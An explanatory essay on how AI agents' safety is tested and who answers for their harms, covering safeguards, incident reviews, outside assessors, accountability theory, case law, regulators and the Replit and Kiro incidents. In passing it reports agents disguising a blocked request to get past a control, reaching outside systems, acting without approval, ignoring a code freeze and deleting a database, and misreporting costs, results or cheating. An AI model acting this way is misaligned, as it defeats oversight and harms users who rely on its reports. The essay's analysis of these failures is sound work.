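Aircraft makers have to show failure rates far below any in the table. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects a failure that would destroy a large aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying.

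Engineers instead make the case that an aircraft is safe by measuring how often individual parts fail, working out which combinations of failures would bring it down, and adding backups until those combinations are rare enough. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. For software, which doesn't wear out, regulators ask developers to specify, review and test the code more strictly the more harm it could do, rather than asking for a failure probability.

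Neither method fits a language model well, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates and nobody can check it line by line against a specification. But a spending limit or a read-only login is ordinary software, so engineers can check it with standard methods.

### Testing the safeguards

Good safeguards also reduce how much people need to prove about the model. Suppose a company will accept one leak of customer data every ten years from an assistant that takes 100,000 actions a year. Without safeguards, the assistant must leak in no more than one action in a million, and showing that would take about three million test runs without a leak. If an approval gate stops 99% of attempted leaks, one attempt in 10,000 actions is acceptable, and 30,000 runs without an attempt are enough. Testers can support the 99% figure by planting about 300 attempted leaks and checking that the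 gate stops all of them.

This calculation assumes that the gate and the model fail independently, as the two aircraft systems do, but they may not. A model that misunderstands a request can repeat the misunderstanding in its summary, and the manager who reads the summary will approve the action. A capable model may also work around a safeguard. When a control blocked an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a process with extra permissions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. Another layer of the same control stopped the second attempt.

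Tests of a safeguard should therefore include both ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts by an agent to get past it. They should also cover the whole system of safeguards. Anthropic corrected its update on Mythos Preview three days after publishing it, to make clear that its staff had attacked one key component of the system that monitors training, not the full system.

Safeguards that rely on monitoring the model also need to be retested with every release, because frontier models are getting harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

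### Learning from incidents

Records of real use contain the long sessions and odd circumstances that testers struggle to stage, but people have to find the incidents in them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, dating from January.

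Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

A violation rate has to be measured over only the occasions when harm was possible. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little opportunity to break into anything. Dividing the four violations by all 481 million therefore makes the rate look too low. The search also relied on one Claude model to judge others, and it could share their blind spots. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to its "increased uncertainty" about its assessments after the disclosures.

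Users' experience is another, less systematic source of evidence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mostly on the writer's own work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which sometimes stopped early and made up excuses, and often oversold their results on very hard tasks. The writer notes that such work makes these problems more common and easier to see. A company could cheaply collect similar reports from its staff. It might use them to decide which failures to test for, though it couldn't calculate a failure rate from them.

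### Outside assessors

A developer decides which tests to run and which results to publish, so outsiders need evidence that it runs its safety process properly. One test is whether it keeps its published commitments. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that partners had access to Mythos Preview well before Anthropic published the discussion on April 7. The complaint holds only if limited early access counts as a release, but a reckless agent could harm partners as easily as the public.

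An outside evaluator can check claims that the public can't, depending on its access and its freedom to publish. METR's staff reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report working only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens a review as evidence, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

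In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms under which six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

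METR has access like a bank examiner's but not the same powers, because examiners have legal authority and METR relies on an agreement with the company it assesses. Six people can't check everything, so what they choose to examine matters a great deal. Still, they can investigate things that no public benchmark measures, such as whether staff followed up an alert or whether a worrying result was missing from a report.

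In November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four groups are less likely than one to miss a problem. A delay matters most when it lasts past a release, because customers will have given the agent their passwords before they can read the assessment.

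### A model held back

Evidence about safety is useful only if a bad result can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

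OpenAI's reported reasons for holding the model back concerned the model's conduct, not its ability. If OpenAI had treated capability as evidence of safety, it would have had no reason to hold the model back. The decision is also evidence about the company, which gave up a planned launch in a competitive market because of its own tests. A published rule would be stronger evidence, because a company that announces its threshold before testing can't quietly lower it when a launch is at stake, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it.

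OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models on Gray Swan's tracker. The delay may have made that improvement possible, but only a test of both models under the same conditions could show it.

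## What it takes to hold someone accountable for an agent's action

Testing can make harmful actions rare, but some will still happen. Each time, a customer, a colleague or a stranger may want an explanation and a remedy.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to judge whether European Union officials answered to anyone, and proposed this narrower definition because the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", with people using the word for almost anything good.

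The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, and the actor does not have to work for it. But a particular forum must be able to question the actor's explanation. A company that publishes a statement after an incident has not given an account in this sense, because it chose what to include and nobody can make it answer follow-up questions.

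Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough for accountability, without any consequences. Bovens includes consequences because an actor who risks nothing is only volunteering information. A consequence need not be a punishment, and the forum need not impose it. Ombudsmen in many countries can't issue formal sanctions, for example, but they can be very effective at getting people redress. The consequence only has to be possible, so a manager who explains a mistake well and keeps the job has still given an account.

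On this definition, an AI agent can't be the accountable party. It can produce an explanation, but no court can fine it, and if its owner retrains it or switches it off, the owner bears the loss. Shavit and colleagues likewise look for an accountable "human entity", which can be a company but not an AI system alone.

### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose a furniture shop owes $600 to a customer named Jo Martin, who cancelled an order. A clerk asks the shop's customer-service agent to pay the day's refunds. The agent searches the payment system for "J. Martin", finds two customers and picks the wrong one. The clerk sees a prompt to approve "$600 to J. Martin" and clicks yes. The money goes to a stranger, and the agent emails Jo Martin that the refund is on its way.

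For anyone to answer properly to Jo Martin, five conditions have to hold.

| Condition | What it means here | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| People can identify the agent and its principal (whoever it acts for) | The shop can tell that its own agent, working for this clerk, made the payment | The agent and six clerks share one login |
| People know what authority it had | A written rule states which refunds it may pay, and up to what amount | Nobody remembers who connected it to the payment system |
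| A record shows what it did | A log holds the search, both results, the choice and the approval | The log holds only the final email |
| Someone must answer | A named manager has to explain the payment to a forum that can impose or trigger consequences | Each company involved refers the customer to another |
| Someone can stop the harm and repair it | Staff can pause the agent and pay the right customer | The agent keeps paying refunds while the complaint waits in a queue |

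The duty to explain depends on identity, authority and a record, since nobody can justify a payment without knowing who made it, under what rule and on what information. Bovens's definition is about judging conduct afterwards, so it doesn't include repair. Repair still belongs on the list because an explanation doesn't give Jo Martin the $600, and the agent may repeat the mistake while people investigate.

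Accountability is fragile because it needs all five conditions. If each held for 90% of an agent's harmful actions, and they failed independently, all five would hold for only 59%. In practice the failures would probably cluster in badly run companies, so the share would be higher. But the conditions can still fail separately, as when a company keeps excellent logs but gives customers nobody to complain to.

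### Causes, blame, liability and openness

The wrong payment had several causes, including the model's choice, the clerk's click and a payment system that accepts a search by name. The shop can learn what to fix from these causes, but not who owes Jo Martin an explanation. That person may be a manager who never touched the refund.

Giving an account need not end in blame, which is a judgement that someone acted badly. The manager might show that the shop had tested the agent carefully and that the error was rare, and the forum might accept that explanation.

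Legal liability is a duty to pay or accept a penalty, which someone can meet without explaining anything. For example, the shop's insurer could send Jo Martin $600 and a form to sign. Someone can also have to explain without being liable, as when a clerk makes a mistake that costs nobody money but still has to explain it to the owner.

Transparency means that information is available, but it doesn't oblige any forum to look at it. The shop could publish every log its agent produces, and still nobody would have to read the logs or answer questions about them. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability because it may give a forum the information it needs.

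### What each party knew and controlled

The shop is the deployer because it runs the agent, but it bought the scaffold from a software firm. That firm uses another company's model, and the agent pays refunds through a payment company's tool.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| User (the clerk) | That refunds were due, and the words in the approval box | Whether to approve, and whether to look up the order first |
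| Deployer (the shop) | Its refund policy, and that some customers share a name | The agent's permissions, the payment limit, the clerk's training and workload |
| Scaffold maker (the software firm) | How the approval box and the log work in every shop that uses them | Whether the box displays an order number, and what the log keeps by default |
| Model developer | How often the model errs in tests, but nothing about this shop | The model's training, and the warnings that come with it |
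| Tool provider (the payment company) | Which login sent the money and to which card, but not why | Whether a name is enough to find a customer, and how to reverse a payment |

Nobody had all the information. The clerk couldn't see that there were two J. Martins. The payment company had both on file but didn't know which one had cancelled an order. Each party can point to something another could have done, as in the example of the unwanted plane ticket to Japan.

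However, their excuses are not equally good. The shop could have required an order number for every refund with almost no effort. The software firm could have put that number in the approval box for all its customers at once. The model developer could have reduced such errors in general, but it had no way to check this one. Shavit and colleagues argue that a key goal in allocating accountability should be giving people incentives to prevent harm as efficiently as possible. Here, that suggests holding the shop and the software firm accountable before the others.

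Who should be held accountable depends on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that if a doctor uses an agent to make diagnoses in a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the company, because a patient at home cannot check the result.

Sometimes the chain is much shorter. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) describes a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find a nearby shop with the cheapest eggs. Operator bought a dozen for $31 without approval and misreported the final cost, despite OpenAI's assurances that the agent would ask for confirmation. OpenAI had built the model and ran the product, so it could hardly blame another company.

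### How responsibility goes missing or lands on the nearest person

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, which is that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. An organisation can deal with this by answering as a single body, making its head answer for everyone, or having each member answer for their own part. These solutions work inside the furniture shop, which is one legal body with an owner, but less well across four companies that have no common head and are connected only by contracts Jo Martin has never seen.

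Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) argues that nobody has enough control over some actions of learning machines to be responsible for them. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do, but the maker of a learning machine doesn't fix its behaviour in advance, and the operator can't predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

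The argument is strongest for actions nobody could have imagined and weaker for ordinary errors, because a kind of mistake is much easier to predict than a particular one. The shop could know that an agent would sometimes confuse two customers with the same name, even though it couldn't know that its agent would choose the wrong J. Martin on a given Tuesday. People hold dog owners and employers responsible for much the same reason. Matthias's gap is therefore mainly about moral guilt, and a company can owe an explanation and a payment without being guilty.

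Responsibility can also fall on someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The paper's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

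The clerk is in this position. The log contains a human approval, so the shop can say that a person authorised the payment. But the box hid the one fact the clerk needed, and the clerk may have had 200 other payments to approve that day. An approval gate can therefore weaken accountability while appearing to provide it. One test is whether the person at the gate had the information, time and authority to refuse.

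Medsker and Virmani (2026) combine several of these worries in *The accountability vacuum*. They define an accountability vacuum as a situation in which an AI system's capacity for consequential action has outpaced the means of attributing responsibility and repairing harm. They name three causes: no single actor controls every link in the causal chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and there are gaps in legal and ethical norms, which were designed for human decisions made one after another.

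Medsker and Virmani also blame the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that can carry out steps without a prompt for each one, while philosophers in the Kantian tradition use it for a rational being that can give itself a moral law. A company that explains a failure by calling its agent autonomous uses the engineer's meaning but implies some of the philosopher's, as if the agent had answered for the act. They reply that when an agent deletes a company's live system, people defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

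This reply weakens their other claim, that such a failure is "everyone's and no one's". If people made all those decisions, those people can explain them. The shop's manager has to explain why the agent could pay on a name alone and say whether anyone had tested it with duplicate names, but doesn't have to explain why a neural network selected one J. Martin over the other. The main thing missing is a reliable way to find the responsible person, question them in time and obtain a remedy.

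Some of the causes are also newer than others. Products with many contributors are familiar. Thousands of suppliers contribute to a car, and the buyer still knows which company to complain to. An agent's speed is a more serious difference, because a person who pays refunds by hand works slowly enough for colleagues to notice a mistake.

Shavit and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that at least one human entity be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. This would rule out the case where everybody refers Jo Martin to somebody else, but it wouldn't rule out a moral crumple zone, since the shop could meet the standard by naming the clerk. They recognise this danger, warning that a party may end up responsible for something it could not reasonably have prevented. To address it, they suggest agreeing on baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, and then asking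 who departed from them.

The words "uncompensated" and "direct" also narrow the standard. If the shop pays Jo Martin, it has compensated the loss, even if nobody explains the error. If Jo Martin missed a rent payment while waiting for the money, the late fee may not count as direct.

### The view that existing law already covers agents

The opposing view is that there is no accountability gap, because the law already holds people and companies responsible for their tools. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It linked to a page with the airline's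 real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied on time and got no refund, although an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also rejected the idea that customers should check one part of a website against another.

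Moffatt won under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. None of these elements depended on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

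The decision has limited weight as a precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a discussion list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) described it as low-level and rather superficial in its analysis, though probably the first of many. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on liability for pre-programmed tools. Still, the result should probably be the same for an agent that pays refunds. Jo Martin's claim may even be simpler, because the shop owed the money before the agent did anything, and paying a stranger doesn't cancel the debt.

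The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a similar position. If the furniture shop's agent also sent Jo Martin's order details to the stranger, the shop would have a data protection problem. The ICO addressed the subject of agents on 8 October 2026, after making enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about cases in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026).

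The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) applied the same principle to online advertising in November. A company that lets an agent run its advertising campaigns can't transfer its responsibility to the agent. It also needs evidence, beyond labels or contractual assurances, of what its suppliers do with people's data. According to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO reasons that organisations can control what an agent may do and what information it can reach, now and for the foreseeable future. This answers Matthias by basing responsibility on control over the agent's permissions instead of over each decision.

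In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its existing consumer-protection powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's report. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

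In Bovens's terms, the FTC is a forum that can oblige the actor to explain itself. Its interest in marketing suggests it may compare what the companies promised with what their products did. Such an investigation needs no new law for agents and no theory of whether a machine can be responsible.

But neither regulator's enquiries have so far established that anyone broke the law. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the ICO's enquiries are not penalties or findings of breach. Earlier the same day, Neely had argued that existing law covers most harms from agents. After reading the ICO's announcement, Neely still advised companies to name an accountable owner for every agent immediately, but conceded that it is an open question whether the law works well enough at the speed these systems are moving.

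### Where the law is unclear about who answers

Data protection law assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. The furniture shop is clearly a controller of its customers' records. The software firm looks like a processor, but it might become a controller if it also used those records to improve its own product.

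In January 2026, the ICO listed the difficulty of determining these roles along the supply chain as one of the new risks of agents, while maintaining that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. Companies that together decide the purposes and means of processing personal data are joint controllers. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains that they need not share responsibility equally, but must set out who is responsible for what. If an agent chooses its own tools as it works, a company may not know in advance which other companies will handle the data.

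The ICO is still working out what to require. It ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the document behind the call creates no binding rules, but the responses will inform a statutory code that the ICO takes into account when it enforces the law.

Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests for evidence from the ICO. Several closely match the conditions for accountability. The ICO asks how companies record an agent's identity with its actions, how they make those records tamper-evident, and how they show people afterwards what an agent did and whose data it used. It also asks what developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal role. The regulator concedes that policy alone can't solve many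 of these problems. So the ICO is confident that organisations are responsible, but much less sure how they can show what happened.

Private contracts add to the uncertainty. Joshi notes that most agent developers disclaim responsibility by offering their products "as-is", and that some release agents as "research previews" while including them in paid plans. Such terms generally don't bind Jo Martin, who never agreed to them, but they can leave the shop to bear a loss that the software firm could have prevented more cheaply. The European Union has dropped a proposed AI Liability Directive that, according to Joshi, would have let consumers sue for damage caused by the fault of developers, providers or users. Existing national law still applies, but the directive might have made it easier to sue a company further up the chain.

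### Proof, speed and remedy

The chatbot's misleading statement was the only wrong in Moffatt's case, and Moffatt had a screenshot of it. An agent takes most of its steps out of the customer's sight, so Jo Martin has only an email about a refund that never arrived. The email is enough for a claim against the shop, which owes the money anyway. But to recover its loss from the software firm, the shop would need more evidence, showing what the agent searched for, what results it got and what the approval box displayed.

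The shop can't reliably reconstruct this later. Agents vary from run to run, so repeating the task may produce the right refund. If the shop asks the model for its reasons, the model generates new text, and the UK AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently disclose cheating when asked about their own conduct. The shop therefore needs a record that the scaffold made at the time.

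Courts can partly make up for missing evidence by inferring that it would not have helped the party that failed to produce it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did this when Air Canada gave no evidence of its bereavement fare, and it accepted Moffatt's figure of $380. It also dismissed the airline's contractual defence because the airline had described the contract without supplying the relevant part. If courts treated missing agent logs the same way, companies would have a good reason to keep them.

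An inference like this helps only someone who knows whom to sue. During a UK AI Security Institute test, a model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project, who had no contract with the Institute or the model's developer. Someone contacted by such accounts can't tell from the messages alone whether an agent is behind them or who operates it. In April 2025, Joshi could find no standard way to mark internet traffic as coming from an AI system. Even if the law clearly makes the operator liable, the victim may be unable to name a defendant.

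Legal remedies are also slow. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first flight booking to the tribunal's order. Suppose the furniture shop's agent pays 200 refunds an hour and sends 1% of them to the wrong person, making 16 wrong payments in an eight-hour day. If the shop checks every evening, it can stop the agent after those 16, but if it waits 300 working days for a court to rule on the first complaint, the agent will have made 4,800.

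Courts don't have to work as fast as agents. Bovens points out that accountability is also preventive, since people behave differently when they expect to answer for their conduct. A shop that expects to pay for every wrong refund has a reason to check daily. But that expectation is much weaker if few victims complain. If only one in 20 complains and the shop compensates only those who do, it bears 5% of the cost of its errors and may decide that better checks aren't worth the money.

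The problem is worse when each person loses little. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $5 each, they lose $50,000 in total, but none of them has much reason to risk a fee like the $125 Moffatt paid to bring a claim, even though a successful claimant usually gets it back. A regulator can handle such cases better than a court that waits for individual claims, because the regulator can look for patterns across many customers and demand records that a customer can't get.

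Money can make up for a missing refund or an excessive air fare, but it can't make a stranger forget a patient's medical record, and it may not bring back a deleted archive. Courts can award damages for some of these losses, but the people affected would much rather someone had been able to stop the agent in time. Before an agent acts in ways that could cause irreversible harm, its deployer has to decide who may stop it, how quickly that person will learn of a problem, and whether the agent should have the power to take such actions at all.

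## What deployed agents disclose, record and allow

Accountability for an agent's mistake depends on what its developers set up beforehand, such as a log and a stop button. Staufer and colleagues checked what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed about such features by 31 December 2025.

Of 95 candidate agents, 30 met the selection criteria. Each had to choose its own tools and be usable by anyone for general work without programming skills. It also had to matter in practice, for example because people often searched for it or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The 30 are 12 chat products, such as Claude Code; five browser agents, which click and type on web pages; and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses set up agents for their own work.

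Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, from documentation, websites, demos and published papers. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, so that all the stop controls, for example, were judged by the same person, and a colleague checked the results. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The team ran no experiments on the agents, so the Index shows what developers document, not whether the controls work.

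| Question | What the documents show | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Can people identify the agent? | 7 agents have stable identifiers that websites can check, and 1 signs its requests | 21 have no documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| Is there a record? | 10 give a detailed trace of actions, and 6 give a summary of the reasoning | 12 have no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
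| Can someone stop it? | 20 have a documented way to pause or stop | 4 act autonomously with no documented stop |
| Is there evidence of safety? | 4 have a system card that covers the agent itself | 25 have no public internal safety results, and 23 have no information on outside testing |

### Whether anyone can tell that an agent acted

Enterprise platforms generally leave it to the business to tell people they are dealing with an AI. If the furniture shop's agent emails Jo Martin, the shop is responsible for disclosing that the sender is an AI, and may not know that it should.

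Websites can have trouble identifying agents because they receive only requests from a computer. Each request normally includes a user-agent string, a short text that names the program sending it. Any program can send any text, so the string proves little unless the site can also check where the request came from. Developers have published strings and internet addresses for this purpose for seven of the 30 agents. Six others send strings like those of the Chrome browser from home or local addresses, which makes their requests look like those of ordinary people browsing.

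OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents that digitally signs its requests. Websites check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. This confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't identify the user behind it, so someone harmed by the agent would still need OpenAI's help to find that user.

Websites may block agents that identify themselves, which gives developers a reason not to identify them. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". On this view, it need not obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. Amazon disagreed, threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself, and sued Perplexity in 2025. Perplexity's comparison is fair in that a shopper may send a friend to the shop, but the shop can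 ask who sent the friend if they cause trouble, which is harder to find out with an agent that doesn't identify itself.

### Records and stop buttons

A summary of an agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for a trace of its actions. For the misdirected refund, a summary might read "found the customer and issued the refund" without mentioning the second J. Martin. For many enterprise platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a business can inspect individual runs. These platforms may need traces most, because their agents often start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody watching.

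Without usage monitoring, a company doesn't know how many actions its agent has taken, so it can't calculate a violation rate. None of the 45 fields covers how long records last or whether someone could alter them, so even the ten agents with detailed traces may lack records that could settle a dispute months later.

The four agents with no documented way to stop them are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agent builder. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop with 20 agents might then hesitate to stop a faulty refund agent, since it would also lose the 19 that work. Once a user sends a request to Comet, they can't easily intervene until it finishes.

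Some products document limits on what an agent may do. Eight of the consumer agents restrict permissions or the actions available to their tools, and seven have defences against prompt injection. Nine of the 30 run in some kind of sandbox, and nine have no documented guardrails. HubSpot's Breeze requires approvals by default when a business creates an agent, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without them.

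### Evidence of safety

Half of the 30 agents come with a published safety framework, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but only five have public internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of safetywashing, because the principles are public while most of the evidence is not. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy have published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

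Even this may overstate how much is disclosed. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but its entry for safety evaluations links to a section on agentic misuse in the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. That section is useful evidence about the model, but it can't cover what happens when a user gives Claude Code a particular set of tools and turns off approvals.

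Of the 240 safety fields (eight for each of 30 agents), 135 (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields. The share of empty safety fields is highest for enterprise agents, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat products at 44%. Enterprise developers tend to treat safety as compliance and data security, and many hold certificates for these, but such certificates don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes such as paying the wrong person.

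The total of 135 somewhat overstates how much evidence is missing, because the eight fields include benchmark performance and known incidents, and a blank under known incidents may mean that nothing has gone wrong. The contrast with capability is also smaller than it first looks, since only nine of the 30 agents have public results on capability benchmarks. Most developers publish few test results on the safety or capability of the finished agent.

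### What a blank field can mean

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something didn't exist. A developer with a "None found" entry may have tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private, or shared them only with buyers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers read English and Mandarin sources and may have missed documents in other languages. The 30 agents come disproportionately from large companies, and products have changed since December 2025.

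Missing public information is still a problem for people outside the company. A buyer can't compare private tests, and a stranger who receives the wrong payment can't use a stop button that only the developer knows about. The finding is a better measure of what outsiders can check than of how safe the products are.

Developers report less on safety than on capability for the underlying models too. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), compares seven leading models on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks, giving 63 possible results of each kind. Developers had reported 36 of the capability results and five of the safety and responsible AI results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI cautions that developers also run their own safety tests, but rarely publish results on shared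 benchmarks that would let anyone compare models.

Filling in the missing results would be of limited help, because scores on two of the nine safety benchmarks, BBQ and WMDP, depend heavily on capability.

In three well-known incidents where a company's preparations failed, the agent's permissions mattered at least as much as its model.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in business software and founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database of executive contacts.

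According to SaaStr, the agent could reach the live database directly while developing the app. Lemkin's team had never imagined that the development version and the preview shared a database. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. The warnings told the model what Lemkin wanted but did not change its access to the database, so the freeze depended entirely on the model following them.

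Much of the public record is what the agent wrote in the chat afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, confirm that the rollback worked.

According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this explanation deserves no more trust than the agent's advice about the rollback. The database's log of commands would be better evidence.

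The Stack dismissed the affair as largely a social media storm and faulted Lemkin for believing the agent about the rollback. The data was restored, so the lasting damage was much smaller than the first posts suggested. But people who build apps without a developer are the least able to check what an agent tells them about a database, and a user who gives up on recovery may lose data that a backup could have restored.

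Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded two days after Lemkin's posts, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, a feature then in beta according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, the two kinds of database run on different systems.

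A named person at the company took responsibility, and the company changed the agent's access rather than just telling it to be more careful. But Lemkin had complained in public, and a customer with no audience might have waited longer.

### Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in a feature that customers use to track their costs. Two months later the Financial Times reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours and had begun when engineers allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes. According to Reuters's summary of that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said the engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention", according to PC Gamer.

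Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a set of permissions attached to an account) had the wrong settings. Amazon says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false.

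These accounts conflict over the second outage but are mostly compatible on the first. An engineer may have given Kiro a role with too much access, and Kiro may then have used it to delete something. If so, the deletion required both the excess access and Kiro's action. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a person might have looked for a smaller repair. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, so readers can't judge how much the agent's choice contributed.

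An AWS spokesperson said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If so, someone either turned that default off or approved the deletion, but the public can't tell which. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it.

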